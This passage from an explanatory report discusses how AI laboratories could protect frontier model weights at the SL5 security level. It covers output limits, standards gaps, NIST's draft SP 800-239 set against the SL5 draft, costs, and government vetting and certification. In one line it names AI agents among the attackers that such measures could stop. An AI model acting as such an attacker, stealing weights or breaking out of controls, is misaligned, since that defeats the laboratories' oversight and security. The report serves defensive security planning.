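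Some experts told RAND that output limits were extremely useful and wouldn't seriously restrict legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views can be right for different systems, which may explain the disagreement. A limit suits an internal research network, where outputs are small and the laboratory controls them, much better than a public service with millions of users.

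Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest ways to reduce the outputs, such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning or sending out only a summary of results. They have not yet chosen a specific limit.

No practical limit protects small secrets, such as an encryption key or a model's architecture, which might fit into an email.

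### NIST's draft and the gaps in existing standards

Until recently, laboratories had no security standard written for AI data centres. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended creating one in phases, starting with current best practice. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 gap analysis of existing standards from the Foundation for American Innovation, found that monitoring tools for ordinary company networks may not be able to handle the amount of data in an AI data centre. Shutting down machines to contain an attack is also expensive because the lost computing time is worth so much. Existing standards rarely call for enough protection against leaking radio signals, except in classified facilities.

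The foundation recommends adapting a proven standard until one exists specifically for AI data centres. The SL5 draft similarly adds requirements to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations already use.

NIST is also working on its own guidance. In July 2026, it published the first draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and accepted public comments until September 25. The draft starts from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and looks for differences, such as the dense use of GPUs and the larger role of the systems that connect an AI data centre to the outside world.

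The draft SL5 standard covers only the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and data storage. It leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project, so most of the routes around isolation that RAND describes are outside its scope. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the draft's recommendations, which include close monitoring of the gateway to the model, minimal access for each user, confidential computing, and human approval before a model goes into production.

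| | SL5 draft | NIST's draft SP 800-239 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The strongest state attackers | Differences between AI data centres and supercomputers |
| Scope | Networks, buildings, chips, staff and suppliers | The computing environment |
| Form | Specific requirements, such as shielded racks | Analysis of threats, with basic recommendations |
| Main user | A laboratory close to automating AI research | Any operator of an AI data centre |

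The two drafts complement each other more than they compete. Most data centres will never need a shielded room, but almost all need secure gateways and firmware. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop includes talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres, so guidance may eventually cover several levels.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* predicts that it will influence federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. Through those contracts, the guidance could affect laboratories sooner than the SL5 draft, which is also voluntary.

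### Cost, speed and help from government

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better protection would require companies to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict what employees can access. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* quotes her as saying that this would slow the companies down and have a real economic cost. If only one laboratory adopted such measures, it could fall behind its competitors.

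Thiergart and colleagues respond that laboratories only have to prepare to work this way for now, and that most experiments could continue outside the Weight Enclaves with less review. This is convincing for buildings and chips, which a laboratory can order in advance, but less so for working habits. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work require full access to the weights, which its SL3 interfaces don't allow. Replacing those tools and retraining researchers could take longer than six months, so laboratories have reason to start on the interfaces now.

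Training one model across several sites may be harder to reconcile with SL5, because the sites have to exchange large updates and the draft would require people to carry them on disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange per day, but they call the idea speculative and have asked for better ones.

In 2024, RAND concluded that it was "currently not possible" for any company to reach SL5. Some experts thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, while others thought SL3 was enough against everyone.

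RAND defines SL5 as protection that could plausibly stop most unlimited operations by leading states, but not all of them, so the pessimists could be right about a single operation. Even a leading state can mount only a handful of these at a time, and making a theft slower and more expensive could persuade it to choose another target. Many SL5 measures also stop weaker attackers, including AI agents.

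The larger weakness is the copy that serves customers. A laboratory could keep its best model in a shielded building, but if it also sold access to that model, a thief could attack the commercial servers instead. Full SL5 protection would then require the laboratory either to keep the model private or to wait for hardware that doesn't exist yet.

Both RAND and the Task Force expect companies to need government help. A private employer can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a security agency can. The NSA's most trusted encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors, and companies can't normally see classified assessments of foreign hackers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, goes further and says laboratories "should frankly be required to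 do a lot more".

Government help also creates a risk, because an agency that vets a laboratory's staff and inspects its buildings learns a great deal about the laboratory's models and could use that position to demand access to them. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of acting against domestic organisations.

Without the government, however, a laboratory would largely have to certify itself. In the SL5 draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager approves its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this provides meaningful assurance. An independent assessor could check the buildings and publish a rating without revealing the details of the defences. Outsiders now have to rely on what the companies disclose and on reports from unnamed sources.
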